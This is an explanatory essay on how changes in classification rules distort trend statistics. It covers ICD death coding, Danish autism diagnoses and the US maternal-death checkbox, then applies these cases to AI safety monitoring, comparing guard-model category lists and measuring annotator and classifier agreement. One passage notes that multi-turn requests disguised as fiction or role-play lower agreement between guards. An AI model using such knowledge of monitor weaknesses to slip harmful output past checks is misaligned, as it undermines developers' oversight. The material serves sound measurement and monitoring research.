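A ratio measures only the net change. Cancer's ratio is close to 1, even though a substantial number of deaths moved in each direction. Some deaths moved from pneumonia to cancer, and others moved from cancer to HIV because ICD-10 accepts that HIV can lead to any cancer. Homicide and suicide also have ratios close to 1, but almost no deaths moved into or out of those categories. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the national total, but it does to someone who wants to know which people died of cancer.

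*The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* looks at those individual movements, using a later and nearly complete file of 2,296,922 double-coded deaths. Its estimates of sensitivity range from 0.26 to 1.00 across categories. Specificity was above 0.98 in every category, but 2% of 2.3 million is about 46,000 deaths, more than twice the number that ICD-9 assigned to Alzheimer's disease in 1996. The main problem the paper identifies is in studies that compare two groups whose deaths fall unevenly across the two revisions, for instance because one group mostly died later. Part of the difference in risk between the groups would then come from the change in coding.

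Ratios also go out of date. Between 1996 and 1998, under ICD-9, recorded Alzheimer's deaths rose only from 21,397 to 22,725, while presenile dementia deaths rose from 11,877 to 15,672. ICD-10 merges nearly all of both categories, so Anderson and colleagues put the ratio for 1998 at 1.69 or more and thought it could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. An analyst who multiplied the 1998 Alzheimer's figure by the 1996 ratio would get about 35,300 deaths, compared with about 38,400 in the merged categories. The corrected series would still show a false rise of almost 9% at the switch to ICD-10.

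Computers did most of the recoding, and errors in their decision tables accounted for part of the apparent drop in tuberculosis and viral hepatitis. Local interpretation also affected the results. ICD-10 required a death certificate to state that a vehicle was a *motor* vehicle, which gave motor vehicle accidents a ratio of 0.85. The US then decided that it was enough for the accident to have happened on a highway or road, and the ratio rose to 0.98 even though the wording of ICD-10 and the deaths were the same.

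The death certificates that were hardest to code were the most likely to be missing from the preliminary report. The software rejected about a fifth of all certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those rejected by hand when the report came out. The software routinely rejected certificates for some rare causes and maternal deaths, so these had no published ratios. Where ratios do exist, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns against applying the national figure to a single age group, race or sex, because causes of death differ between groups.

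This is still about the best evidence available. *Cause-of-death data series to monitor cause-specific mortality across time and space* reports that very few countries have double-coded their deaths. It lists the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and says that samples outside the US were large enough only for very broad categories.

### The hospital switch of 2015

American hospitals use their own, more detailed version of the ICD, and they switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015. Without records coded under both systems, researchers can still estimate the effect of the new codes with an interrupted time series. They fit one trend to the months before the switch and another to the months after, and treat the gap between the two lines as the effect.

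*Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* examined injured adults aged 19 to 44 in 12 states, using data from 2011 to 2017. At the switch, the recorded rates of traumatic brain injury, unintentional injury and mild injury all rose significantly, as did those of injuries from firearms, drowning, suffocation and machinery. Other categories fell. The coding change probably explains these shifts, since young adults in 12 states are unlikely to have started having more machinery accidents from one month to the next.

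Recorded opioid-related hospital stays jumped at the same switch, but this jump is harder to interpret. The country was in an opioid epidemic, so people expected an increase and could easily mistake a coding artifact for a real one. An interrupted time series can separate the two only if the real increase is gradual. If a dangerous new supply of drugs had arrived that October, analysts using this method would have attributed the resulting hospital stays to the coding change. Double coding avoids this problem because it doesn't compare different months.

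### Dying with a disease and dying from it

Harteloh (2025), in *COVID-19 as cause of death*, coded 51,288 Dutch death certificates twice. These were all the certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19, excluding accidents, suicides and violence. Both codings used ICD-10, but only one applied a special instruction that the WHO issued to countries in April 2020. The instruction was to count nearly every natural death as a COVID-19 death if COVID-19 appeared anywhere in the causal part of the certificate.

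Under that special instruction, COVID-19 was the underlying cause in 93.7% of the cases. Under the ordinary rule, which requires the disease to have started the chain of events leading to death, the share was 76.2%. It fell to 49.1% when Harteloh also applied the rule that had greatly reduced the number of deaths attributed to pneumonia, and gave precedence to illnesses such as dementia or diabetes if the doctor had listed them as contributing. The COVID-19 death count under the special instruction was 1.23 times the count under the ordinary rule alone and 1.91 times the count under both rules.

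The lowest figure is the most open to argument, because ICD-10 has that rule for pneumonia and Harteloh extended it to COVID-19 by analogy. His explanation of the gap is still convincing. The WHO wanted to follow an epidemic, so it counted people who died *with* the disease as well as those who died *from* it, while cause-of-death statistics normally try to count only the second group. Doctors also listed COVID-19 as merely contributing on more of the certificates over time, from 4.7% in 2020 to 16.4% in 2022, so a single ratio for all three years would be wrong for each of them.

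AI incident data has the same ambiguity. A fraud in which the criminal used a chatbot to fix his spelling is an incident *with* AI, but under CSET's definition it probably isn't one *from* AI. If a database switched from counting both kinds to counting only the second, its total could fall by a large share, even though each count was correct under its own definition.

### First results from ICD-11

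ICD-11 came into effect in 2022, and countries are moving to it slowly. The US began using ICD-10 seven years after its publication. Anderson (2023), in *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US*, lists another comparability study among the tasks for the US move to ICD-11. The Pan American Health Organization's *Transition to ICD-11* recommends a dual coding pathway alongside the operational one.

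One early test comes from Lebanon, where hospitals reported 21,938 deaths for 2022. In *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10*, Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026) assigned each death an underlying cause under both ICD-10 and ICD-11.

| Category | ICD-10 | ICD-11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 7,278 | 3,224 | 0.44 |
| Cancer | 2,891 | 1,751 | 0.61 |
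| COVID-19 | 1,099 | 1,885 | 1.72 |
| Ill-defined causes | 2,781 | 7,347 | 2.64 |
| All deaths | 21,938 | 21,938 | 1.00 |

These shifts are far larger than most of those in the American study, and they shouldn't all be attributed to ICD-11. Both revisions define an underlying cause the same way, and their rules for choosing it are supposed to match. But the study used one program to choose the cause for ICD-10 and another for ICD-11, because the second works only with the new codes. Harb and colleagues say they can't explain some of the results, such as why pancreatic cancer left the list of 20 leading causes and prostate cancer joined it. They recommend repeating the comparison with one program for both revisions.

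The software that tabulates deaths can change the totals by itself. The count of diabetes deaths in Lebanon's hospitals was 414 under ICD-10, 379 with short ICD-11 codes, and 90 with full ICD-11 codes, which add details such as complications. The full codes describe patients better, but the software didn't recognize many of them and rejected them as invalid. Anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that diabetes deaths had fallen by more than three quarters.

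*ICD-11 and diabetes*, a 2026 review, doubts that a conversion table would be an easier way to connect the two lists. It reports that the WHO's tables don't cover every code, and that the new list lets a disease sit under several headings, while the old one was a simple tree. Canada checked more than 100 of its national health indicators and found that most had an equivalent in ICD-11, though some needed extra codes to stay as specific as before.

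### How much of Denmark's autism increase was recording

A death certificate records an event that certainly happened, but an autism diagnosis depends on where a clinician sets the threshold and whether anyone brings the child to a clinician. Recorded cases of autism have risen steeply in many countries, and researchers have argued for decades about how much of the rise reflects a real increase in the condition.

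In 1994 Denmark replaced ICD-8 with ICD-10. Hjordis Osk Atladottir, a public health researcher in Aarhus, explains in Consultant360's *Reporting may explain rise in Danish autism cases* that ICD-8 defined autism so poorly that there were almost no diagnoses under it. In 1995 the national registers began to include diagnoses from outpatient visits. Until then they had covered only patients admitted to hospital, and few autistic children need to be admitted.

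Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, used those dates to estimate how much of the increase came from changes in recording. They followed all 677,915 children born alive in Denmark from 1980 through 1991 until diagnosis, emigration, death or the end of 2011, whichever came first. They compared diagnosis rates before and after the changes among children born at the same time, because comparing children born in 1980 with those born in 1991 would have mixed any real change between generations with the change in recording. Their analysis used a Cox regression, which estimates how likely a child without a diagnosis is to receive one at a given moment, and switched each child from the old recording rules to the new ones on the actual dates of the changes.

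The new criteria alone could explain 33% of the increase in recorded prevalence, the outpatient records alone 42%, and both together 60%. The first two figures add up to more than the third because the effects overlap. A child diagnosed at an outpatient clinic in 1996 may have needed both changes to appear in the register.

News reports concentrated on the estimate that changes in recording explain 60% of the rise, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 87%. The range is probably so wide, even in a study of an entire country, because few cases were recorded under the old rules. Live Science's *Autism's Rise* reports 3,956 diagnoses, 95% of them after 1995, which leaves only about 200 from earlier years. A developer with millions of conversations could easily have the same problem if the old classifier had hardly ever flagged the harm in question.

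That leaves about 40%, which includes everything the two dated changes don't account for and so isn't necessarily a real increase in autism. In a statement from Aarhus University, Parner called for research into what else could explain it. Earlier diagnosis may be part of the explanation. *Autism Prevalence Trends Over Time in Denmark* (Parner, Schendel and Thorsen) compared children born in 1998–1999 with children born in 1994–1995. At age three, the younger group was 69% more likely to have a diagnosis. By age eleven the difference had shrunk to 23%, so much of the early gap came from children whom doctors would otherwise have diagnosed later. Faster detection could distort a chart of AI misuse in the same way. If a developer starts catching abusive accounts in their first week instead of their third month, this month's new accounts will look worse than last month's did at the same age.

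The dated changes can't explain the later rise in diagnoses, either. *Trends and incidence rates of neurodevelopmental disorders in Danish children and adolescents* found that new diagnoses kept rising substantially between 2000 and 2024, long after the registers had stabilized. By age 18, 6.5% of boys and 3.9% of girls had an autism diagnosis. The study's estimates also depend on the case definition, even for the same children and years. The share with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by age 18 is 6.9% if only hospital diagnoses count and 8.7% if prescriptions count too.

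Some of the later rise may be unannounced category drift. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010*, which covers the UK and Sweden, notes that autistic traits in the general population appear to have stayed about as common while diagnoses increased. Some evidence from Sweden also suggests that recently diagnosed children have milder symptoms on average, which would fit a lower threshold for diagnosis. The new diagnoses aren't necessarily wrong, since clinicians may have learned to recognize people they used to miss, including women. In the previous section's terms, sensitivity may have gone up or specificity may have gone down, and we can't tell which from the count of diagnoses.

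An American estimate of the recording effect is much lower. According to *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion*, the sociologists King and Bearman examined the records of 7,003 clients of California's developmental services and attributed 26.4% of the growth in the autism caseload between 1992 and 2005 to diagnostic change alone. Some clients had an earlier diagnosis replaced with autism, and others had autism added to an existing diagnosis of intellectual disability. An analyst can spot replacements by comparing the two categories, because one shrinks as the other grows, but an addition leaves the old category unchanged. The California and Danish figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different changes in different systems, but they do rule out a standard discount for autism figures everywhere.

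### The checkbox and the American maternal death rate

For years, maternal mortality in the United States seemed to be getting much worse. Researchers still disagree about whether it was, mainly because they dispute how a pregnancy checkbox on death certificates affected the count.

Death certificates used to miss many maternal deaths, because a doctor would write down a stroke or a hemorrhage and not mention that the woman had just given birth. A 2003 revision of the standard US certificate therefore added a question about whether the woman was pregnant when she died or had been within the past year. The question increased the share of these deaths that were recorded as maternal, but it also introduced a new source of error, since a doctor or clerk can tick the wrong box.

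Even a low error rate on death certificates can inflate the count of maternal deaths. If 50,000 women of childbearing age died in a year of causes unrelated to pregnancy, and 1% of their certificates had the wrong box ticked, 500 deaths would be falsely counted as maternal. The annual national count is only several hundred, according to Scientific American's *Why Maternal Mortality Rates Are Getting Worse across the U.S.*, so errors on that scale could account for a large part of it. This is the same rare-harm problem as in the chatbot example.

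States added the pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates at different times between 2003 and 2017, which hid the break in the data. Imagine ten states of equal size, each with a true rate of 10 deaths per 100,000 births and a recorded rate of 20 once it has the checkbox. If all ten had switched in the same year, the national rate would have doubled, and people would have checked whether the forms had changed. If one state switches each year, the national rate rises by one point a year for a decade, which looks just like a health system slowly getting worse. A developer that rolls out a new classifier one country or product at a time will produce the same kind of gradual trend in its incident data.

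The official statisticians knew there was a problem and stopped publishing a national maternal mortality rate in 2007. Other researchers kept calculating one from the raw records, often without properly allowing for the pregnancy checkbox, and looked for causes in cesarean sections, older mothers and chronic illness. In Texas, the recorded rate more than doubled between 2010 and 2012, from 18.6 to 38.7 deaths per 100,000 live births, according to *How can we prevent pregnancy-related deaths* in Contemporary OB/GYN. The age and health of mothers change slowly, so they are unlikely to have doubled the death rate in two years.

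*Maternal Mortality in the United States* (Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the maternal death rate without relying on the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates. It counted a death as maternal only if the written causes of death mentioned pregnancy. The resulting rate was lower than the official one and stable, as Medical Xpress' *Good news* (2024) reported. Deaths from direct obstetric causes, meaning complications of the pregnancy or birth itself, declined. In the official series, deaths had risen substantially under vague headings such as "other specified pregnancy-related conditions", where one would expect a death to be recorded if the only sign of pregnancy was a ticked box.

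The CDC and other critics hold that the reanalysis undercounts maternal deaths. If a woman dies of heart failure three weeks after giving birth, and the doctor writes "heart failure" and ticks the pregnancy box, the official method counts her. The reanalysis leaves her out, although the box exists to identify deaths like hers. But the official method may also count a woman who dies of cancer at 44 and hasn't been pregnant for ten years, if the doctor ticks the wrong box. The reanalysis correctly excludes her.

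So the reanalysis probably does understate the level of maternal mortality. It could still get the trend right if it missed a constant share of deaths, because the percentage change would be the same. That depends on whether doctors mentioned pregnancy in the written causes as often after the checkbox was added as before. They may have mentioned it less, reasonably thinking they had already given the information elsewhere on the form. The reanalysis would then have missed a growing share of maternal deaths, and a flat line could hide a real rise. Double coding can't settle this, since recoding a certificate doesn't reveal whether the woman was pregnant. Someone has to check medical records or match the deaths to birth certificates.

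Recent figures are even harder to interpret. The abstract of the reanalysis mentions reports that maternal mortality nearly doubled between 2018 and 2021. Every state had the box by 2018, so its gradual adoption can't explain the increase. The pandemic must have caused some of it by killing pregnant women. It could also have added false cases, because when more women die of any cause, the same rate of wrongly ticked boxes produces more false maternal deaths. But the false cases would have doubled this way only if women's deaths from other causes had also doubled.

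The CDC has a second source, the Pregnancy Mortality Surveillance System, which counts deaths up to a year after a pregnancy, while the standard maternal death rate stops at 42 days. *Trends in Pregnancy-Related Mortality in the United States* describes how the system sorts deaths from 2005 to 2024 into nine mutually exclusive causes, such as hemorrhage and infection, with a new code for COVID-19 from 2020. The system publishes figures by region, not by state, so Commonwealth Fund's *Maternal Mortality in the United States, 2025* (2025) used death certificate data to compare states. It found fewer than 25 deaths per 100,000 births in six states, including California and Massachusetts, and at least twice that in nine others and Washington, D.C., most of them in the South. If some states fill in the pregnancy checkbox more carefully than others, part of that gap is also an artifact. But the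 report also points to lower investment in maternal health in the Deep South, which is a good reason to think much of the gap is real.

The checkbox probably produced most of the long rise before 2018, and the true level probably lies between the two methods' estimates. Scientific American reports that more than 80% of the deaths are preventable, and a hospital can learn from each case how to prevent the next one without knowing the national trend.

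### What AI monitoring can borrow

These methods carry over well to AI safety monitoring. A developer can label the same conversations under the old and new rules and divide one count by the other, as a later section describes. The comparison needs to cover the software as well as the codebook, as Lebanon's diabetes figures show. A developer who changes the rules and the classifier on the same day won't know which one changed the counts. The ratio may also need replacing sooner than expected. The Alzheimer's ratio was off by 9% after two years, even though causes of death change slowly in a population, and people change how they use chatbots much faster.

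Developers can re-examine past incidents more easily than epidemiologists can. A death certificate is a few lines a doctor wrote about a patient whom nobody can examine again, whereas a conversation log contains much of the event itself. As long as the developer keeps the log, reviewers can return to it with new questions, such as whether it contains manipulation, even if the codebook had no such category at the time. They still can't see what the user did with the answer, just as epidemiologists can't tell from a certificate whether a box was ticked correctly.

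AI monitoring lacks the fixed total that death statistics have. Each person dies once, and nearly every death produces one certificate. When recorded pneumonia deaths dropped in 1999, statisticians knew the missing deaths had to be listed under other causes, and they found them. When a developer's harassment count falls, the missing cases may have moved to another label, merged into fewer incidents because someone began counting accounts instead of messages, or dropped below the threshold for a flag and left no record. The developer has no count of all harmful events to check against. In this respect, counting AI harms is more like counting autism cases than deaths. Even with a whole country's registers and exact dates for both changes, autism researchers could only narrow the share of the increase due to recording to between 33% and 87%.

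The WHO also maintains the ICD centrally and issues a dated release when it changes the codes. WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026), for example, lists updated rules for causes of death. National agencies then announce when they will adopt a revision, so an analyst can still look up decades later which rules applied to a given death. No organization has that role for AI harms. Each company and each database keeps its own list of categories and can change it at any time. If a language model applies the labels, a new version of the model can change what they mean even if nobody edits the list. The Danish study was possible only because the researchers knew when the codes had changed. An outsider who wanted to do the same with a company's misuse figures would first have to find out when its rules had changed.

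## Experiments in which people and models label the same material

Researchers can study labels without knowing when a developer changed its rules by giving several people or models the same text and comparing the results. Because the text is identical, any difference in the counts comes from the labelers, their instructions or their lists of categories.

### Six collections of abusive posts

Much of the early work dealt with abuse on social media. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared six public collections of posts that different teams had labeled for hate, toxicity and similar categories. The teams often used the same word for different things. In one collection, "hate speech" consists of racist and sexist posts, while in another it covers hatred of any targeted group. The second collection also treats "hate speech" and "offensive" as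 mutually exclusive, so a post that is both gets only one label.

Some labels were inconsistent even within a single collection. The instructions for labeling a set of Wikipedia comments define insults, threats and obscenity as kinds of toxicity. But the labelers marked 317 comments as obscene, 301 as insults and 22 as threats without marking them as toxic.

To compare the categories, Fortuna and colleagues represented the words of each post as numbers that reflect their meaning, averaged these over each category, and measured the distances between the averages. Posts labeled "sexism" in one collection were closer to the "toxic" Wikipedia comments than to posts labeled "misogyny" in a third collection. Besides different definitions, the way the posts were collected may have contributed, because they came from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, and several teams had found them by searching for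 slurs.

They also ran Perspective, the toxicity classifier, on all six collections. It identified "hate speech" best in one of the Twitter collections and worst in the Wikipedia comments, even though it uses the same categories as the Wikipedia collection. An analyst who added up "hate speech" across the six collections would be combining counts of different things.

In *THOS* (2023), a collection of labeled tweets, about 55% of the posts classed as hate speech contain no offensive language. A developer who tracked hate speech with a filter for offensive language would miss more than half of it.

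### Agreement beyond chance

Two labelers who both call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they never agree about a harmful case. Researchers therefore use **Cohen's kappa**, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by luck. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

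Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 messages and each flags 10, but only five of the flagged messages are the same. They agree on 90 messages, the five they both flagged and the 85 they both passed. If each had flagged 10% at random, they would both have flagged 1% and both passed 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had flagged 50 messages, with 45 in common, they would still agree on 90, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

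A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also measure agreement beyond chance, but for more than two labelers. Models can apply categories consistently when the categories are clear. When seven language models sorted 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests by format, every pair of models had a kappa above 0.9.

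High raw agreement can hide a lot of disagreement about a rare harm. In *MUSE* (2026), a GPT-5.2 judge and WildGuard, an open safety classifier from Allen AI, labeled 1,175 replies to openly harmful requests. They agreed on 98.3% of the replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65. The published figures imply that the judge flagged about 37 replies as harmful and that WildGuard flagged only about 19 of those.

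Kappa can also make labels look worse than they are. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a chatbot had refused to answer, then repeated the question with the conversation translated into other languages. One model's answers matched 99.89% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.00. The set contained almost no refusals, so a single inconsistent answer was enough to reduce alpha to zero. Readers need both the percentage agreement and alpha, and preferably the full table of who flagged what.

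### What instructions do

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much instructions affect agreement. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions. The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with only a short definition and the other with detailed guidelines.

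| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't improve agreement. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinion, probably because they were also relying on their own opinion. This matters when interpreting a company's figures from its published categories. OpenAI defines harassment for users of its moderation tool as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which leaves "harassing" undefined. Companies' internal rules can be much longer. Röttger and colleagues mention a leaked 300-page Facebook guide for moderators. Without the internal rules, an outsider probably couldn't reproduce a company's count.

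Better agreement makes the labeling rule easier to inspect and change, but it doesn't make the labels correct, since 20 people can consistently apply a bad rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that labelers also record which guideline they relied on for each item, because that information is otherwise lost. A developer who later rewrites a guideline could then find the cases that depended on it.

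### The lists that guard models use

Many developers now leave the first round of labeling to **guard models**, which classify a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Some also label the kind of harm. Their lists of harm categories differ, and one company's list can change between versions.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 11 categories for Llama Guard 2 and 14 for Llama Guard 3, which added defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse (attempts to misuse a tool that runs code). The definitions of the original 11 stayed the same, but defamation took fifth place, so the categories from the old fifth onward each moved down by one. The code S10 therefore changed from self-harm to hate. If a chart stored only the codes, its S10 line would switch from counting self-harm to counting hate on the day of the upgrade.

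New categories can also change how often old ones are used. False information about where to vote had no obvious place in the old list, so flags for it are mostly new. But the new code interpreter abuse category covers denial-of-service attacks, which could already have counted as cybercrime under "non-violent crimes". Because the model can name several categories at once, the new label may replace the old one or appear beside it.

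Llama Guard models with the same version number can use different lists of harm categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a model with 14 categories, while *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes a smaller one with 13, based on the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 also uses the MLCommons list, and NVIDIA notes that it adds a code interpreter abuse category for text only. Developers can also replace the default categories with their own, so "flagged by Llama Guard" could refer to almost any list.

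In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a new model for its moderation tool. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the model added two categories, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", bringing the total to 13. OpenAI also recalibrated the scores to better match the probability of a violation. A developer who flagged everything with a score above 0.7 may therefore have seen the number of flagged items change even in the old categories. OpenAI expected scores to be more consistent from then on, but it still warns in its current guide that rules based on them may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

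Other lists use much broader categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a guard with an "Unethical Acts" category that covers hate speech, harassment, insults, threats, defamation and extremism, and a "Jailbreak" category for prompts that explicitly try to override the model's instructions. Google's ShieldGemma has only four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard doesn't name a category, as *ThinkGuard* (2025) points out.

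The table applies these definitions to the man who posed as a counsellor to get abusive messages for his former partner.

| Tool | Categories it can report | Likely label for the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14 | Non-violent crimes, if the demand for money counts as a scam; otherwise possibly safe |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | Harassment |
| Qwen3Guard | 9 | Unethical Acts |
| ShieldGemma | 4 | Harassment |
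| WildGuard | None | Harmful |

None of these tools has a category for manipulation. Qwen3Guard's "Jailbreak" category is the closest to policy evasion, but the man's false job title probably wouldn't count as a jailbreak because he never openly told the chatbot to ignore its instructions.

Two lists can define a category differently even when they give it the same name. Meta's definition of hate includes attacks on people because of a serious disease. OpenAI's mentions disability but not disease, and hateful content about groups it doesn't list, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The same insult to cancer patients could therefore count as hate under Meta's definitions and harassment under OpenAI's.

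Researchers often try to translate one list of harm categories into another. *Aegis2.0* (2025) maps OpenAI's "violence" to three of its own categories, which cover violence, criminal planning and illegal weapons. It maps "sexual", "hate" and "harassment" each to a set of categories that includes "profanity" as an alternative. An analyst with only the totals couldn't tell how many violence cases belong in each of the three categories, or how many profanity cases belong under each OpenAI category.

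*SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic language models, converts several datasets to the MLCommons list of harm categories. It files one dataset's "microaggression" category under "Others (non-harm)" because the dataset's creators had described such remarks as positive or neutral stereotypes. That decision is reasonable, but anyone who compared the counts before and after the conversion would see a category of harm disappear.

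*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that more detailed category lists show where a guard fails and are easier to match to another organization's rules, but warns that some categories will have very few examples. *Shieldstral* (2026) combines several lists into 11 broad classes with 73 subcategories for training, then uses a separate, hand-designed list for evaluation. The two lists share only their general structure, so the evaluation results don't directly show how well the guard learned each training category.

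### Disagreement about whether text is harmful

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested three guard models on the same replies. They put 346 harmful questions to five open language models under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents that covered the topic but didn't answer the question, and with unrelated documents. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard each labeled the resulting 6,920 replies as safe or unsafe.

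Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappa with each of the others was slightly below 0.5. The shares of replies that the three guards flagged differed much less overall than on particular subjects.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
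| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

Of the 400 replies about fraud, Llama Guard flagged 59 and ShieldGemma flagged one. ShieldGemma has no category for fraud, which probably explains most of the difference. A developer who switched from Llama Guard to ShieldGemma would see total flags rise by about a fifth, flags for fraud almost disappear and flags for chemical weapons double, even if users and models behaved as before.

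Comparisons between models and conditions were more reliable. Indira Saravanan and Fraser report that the three guards' results showed broadly consistent trends when averaged over many replies. This supports using the same guard to compare two chatbots on overall safety, but it gives less support to a chart of individual harms.

How much guards agree also depends on the material. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 186 of 200 replies (kappa 0.84), but they only had to tell whether a model had refused or complied, and the sample contained plenty of both. *MUSE* found lower agreement on harder material. When attackers disguised their requests over several turns, kappa between WildGuard and the GPT-5.2 judge was at most 0.53, and most of the disputed replies had partly complied with a request framed as fiction or role-play. If users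 learn to disguise requests this way, two guards that used to produce similar counts could start to produce different ones.

Some of the disagreement is about policy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six language models 300 requests for financial and similar regulated advice or for automated decisions about people. The share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81% across the models. For 56 requests about violence and other obvious harms, no model rated more than 7% safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged most of the chatbot's replies to the first group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Haiku's judgment would be correct under Meta's "specialized advice" category, but OpenAI's moderation list has no such category. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent, but even a more capable model can't determine which policy a developer has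 in mind.

The labels used to score guards also reflect a policy about what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team compared guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. On prompts from a dataset called Aegis, WildGuard scored 89.4 and the larger of two common ShieldGemma versions scored 69.0. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the same ShieldGemma version scored 80.5 and WildGuard scored 72.1. The guards were the same in both tests, but OpenAI's dataset labels more borderline prompts as safe.

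Qwen3Guard deals with this by adding a third label, "controversial". To find such cases in the training data, the Qwen Team trained a strict model and a loose one and marked the items on which the two models disagreed. The user then decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe. With the largest Qwen3Guard, counting it as unsafe gives a score of 91.4 on Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's dataset, while counting it as safe gives 76.0 and 81.3. The report's headline average uses the better setting for each dataset. This overstates how well the guard would work in practice, because a developer monitoring live traffic doesn't have correct labels to show which setting is better.

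Some apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the benchmark labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual check of a classifier's errors on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share of them to ambiguous or doubtful labels. The benchmarks had labeled some prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft as safe. The classifier's developers did the checking, so they had some incentive to blame the benchmarks, but these examples support their conclusion.

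### Disagreement about which harm it is

When guard models differ on whether text is harmful, the total number of harmful texts they count differs too. When they both flag the text but label it differently, the total stays the same and only the counts in each category change, as in the example with the two codebooks. Researchers have tested differences in labeling much less, partly because the models' category lists don't match.

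*TRACE* (2026) could test only four of its guards on whether they assigned the right category from a user-supplied list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that it can't score several well-known guards against its own category list because theirs are different. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares guards on 3,000 Polish prompts, which people labeled separately under each guard's rules. This is fair to the guards, but it gives each one its own set of correct labels, so two guards could both score perfectly and still report different numbers of harmful prompts.

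*Aegis2.0* counts a predicted category as correct if it matches any of the labels its translation table leads to. A guard model could therefore get credit for labeling a hateful post "profanity". This is good enough for a developer who only wants to block the post, but it hides mislabeling that matters to a developer who wants to know whether hate is increasing.

The Qwen Team tested Qwen3Guard's categories against human labels, using only text already known to be unsafe. The model did well on most categories but not on copyright, which the team attributes to the rarity of copyright examples. Broad categories make this test easier because a model with an "Unethical Acts" category doesn't have to distinguish an insult from a threat.

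People also find finer distinctions harder. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two people labeled 300 chatbot replies in Bengali. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.586 when they only had to separate safe from unsafe, but 0.286 with four labels. They mainly had trouble deciding between "partial" and "harmful", so they disagreed about the degree of harm, not its kind. A developer who publishes separate counts for severe and moderate incidents should expect the split to be less reliable than the total.

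### How reliably people recognize manipulation

Manipulation is probably harder to label than toxicity. An insult is visible in the text, but to recognize manipulation a reader often needs to know what the speaker wants and whether the claims are true. For example, a gentle message about an invented illness can look the same as one about a real illness.

In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students read dialogues and decided whether they contained manipulation and, if so, which techniques. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.429. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to label but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. This fits the idea that missing facts are part of the problem, since a reader can't tell feigned innocence from real innocence without knowing what happened.

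Lawyers' language is also hard to label consistently, even for people who wrote the labeling scheme. For *CLAIM* (2025), four researchers labeled courtroom dialogues using their own scheme, then checked their agreement on 100 of them. Krippendorff's alpha for the techniques was 0.41.

Both results are higher than the 0.15 and 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found for hate speech without detailed guidelines, and much lower than the 0.78 they found with them. So these studies don't show that people label manipulation less reliably than toxicity in general. Different people labeled different material, and kappa depends on how common the label is. A proper test would give the same people equally detailed guidelines for both. Agreement on manipulation is unlikely to reach 0.78, but the difference might be smaller than it seems.

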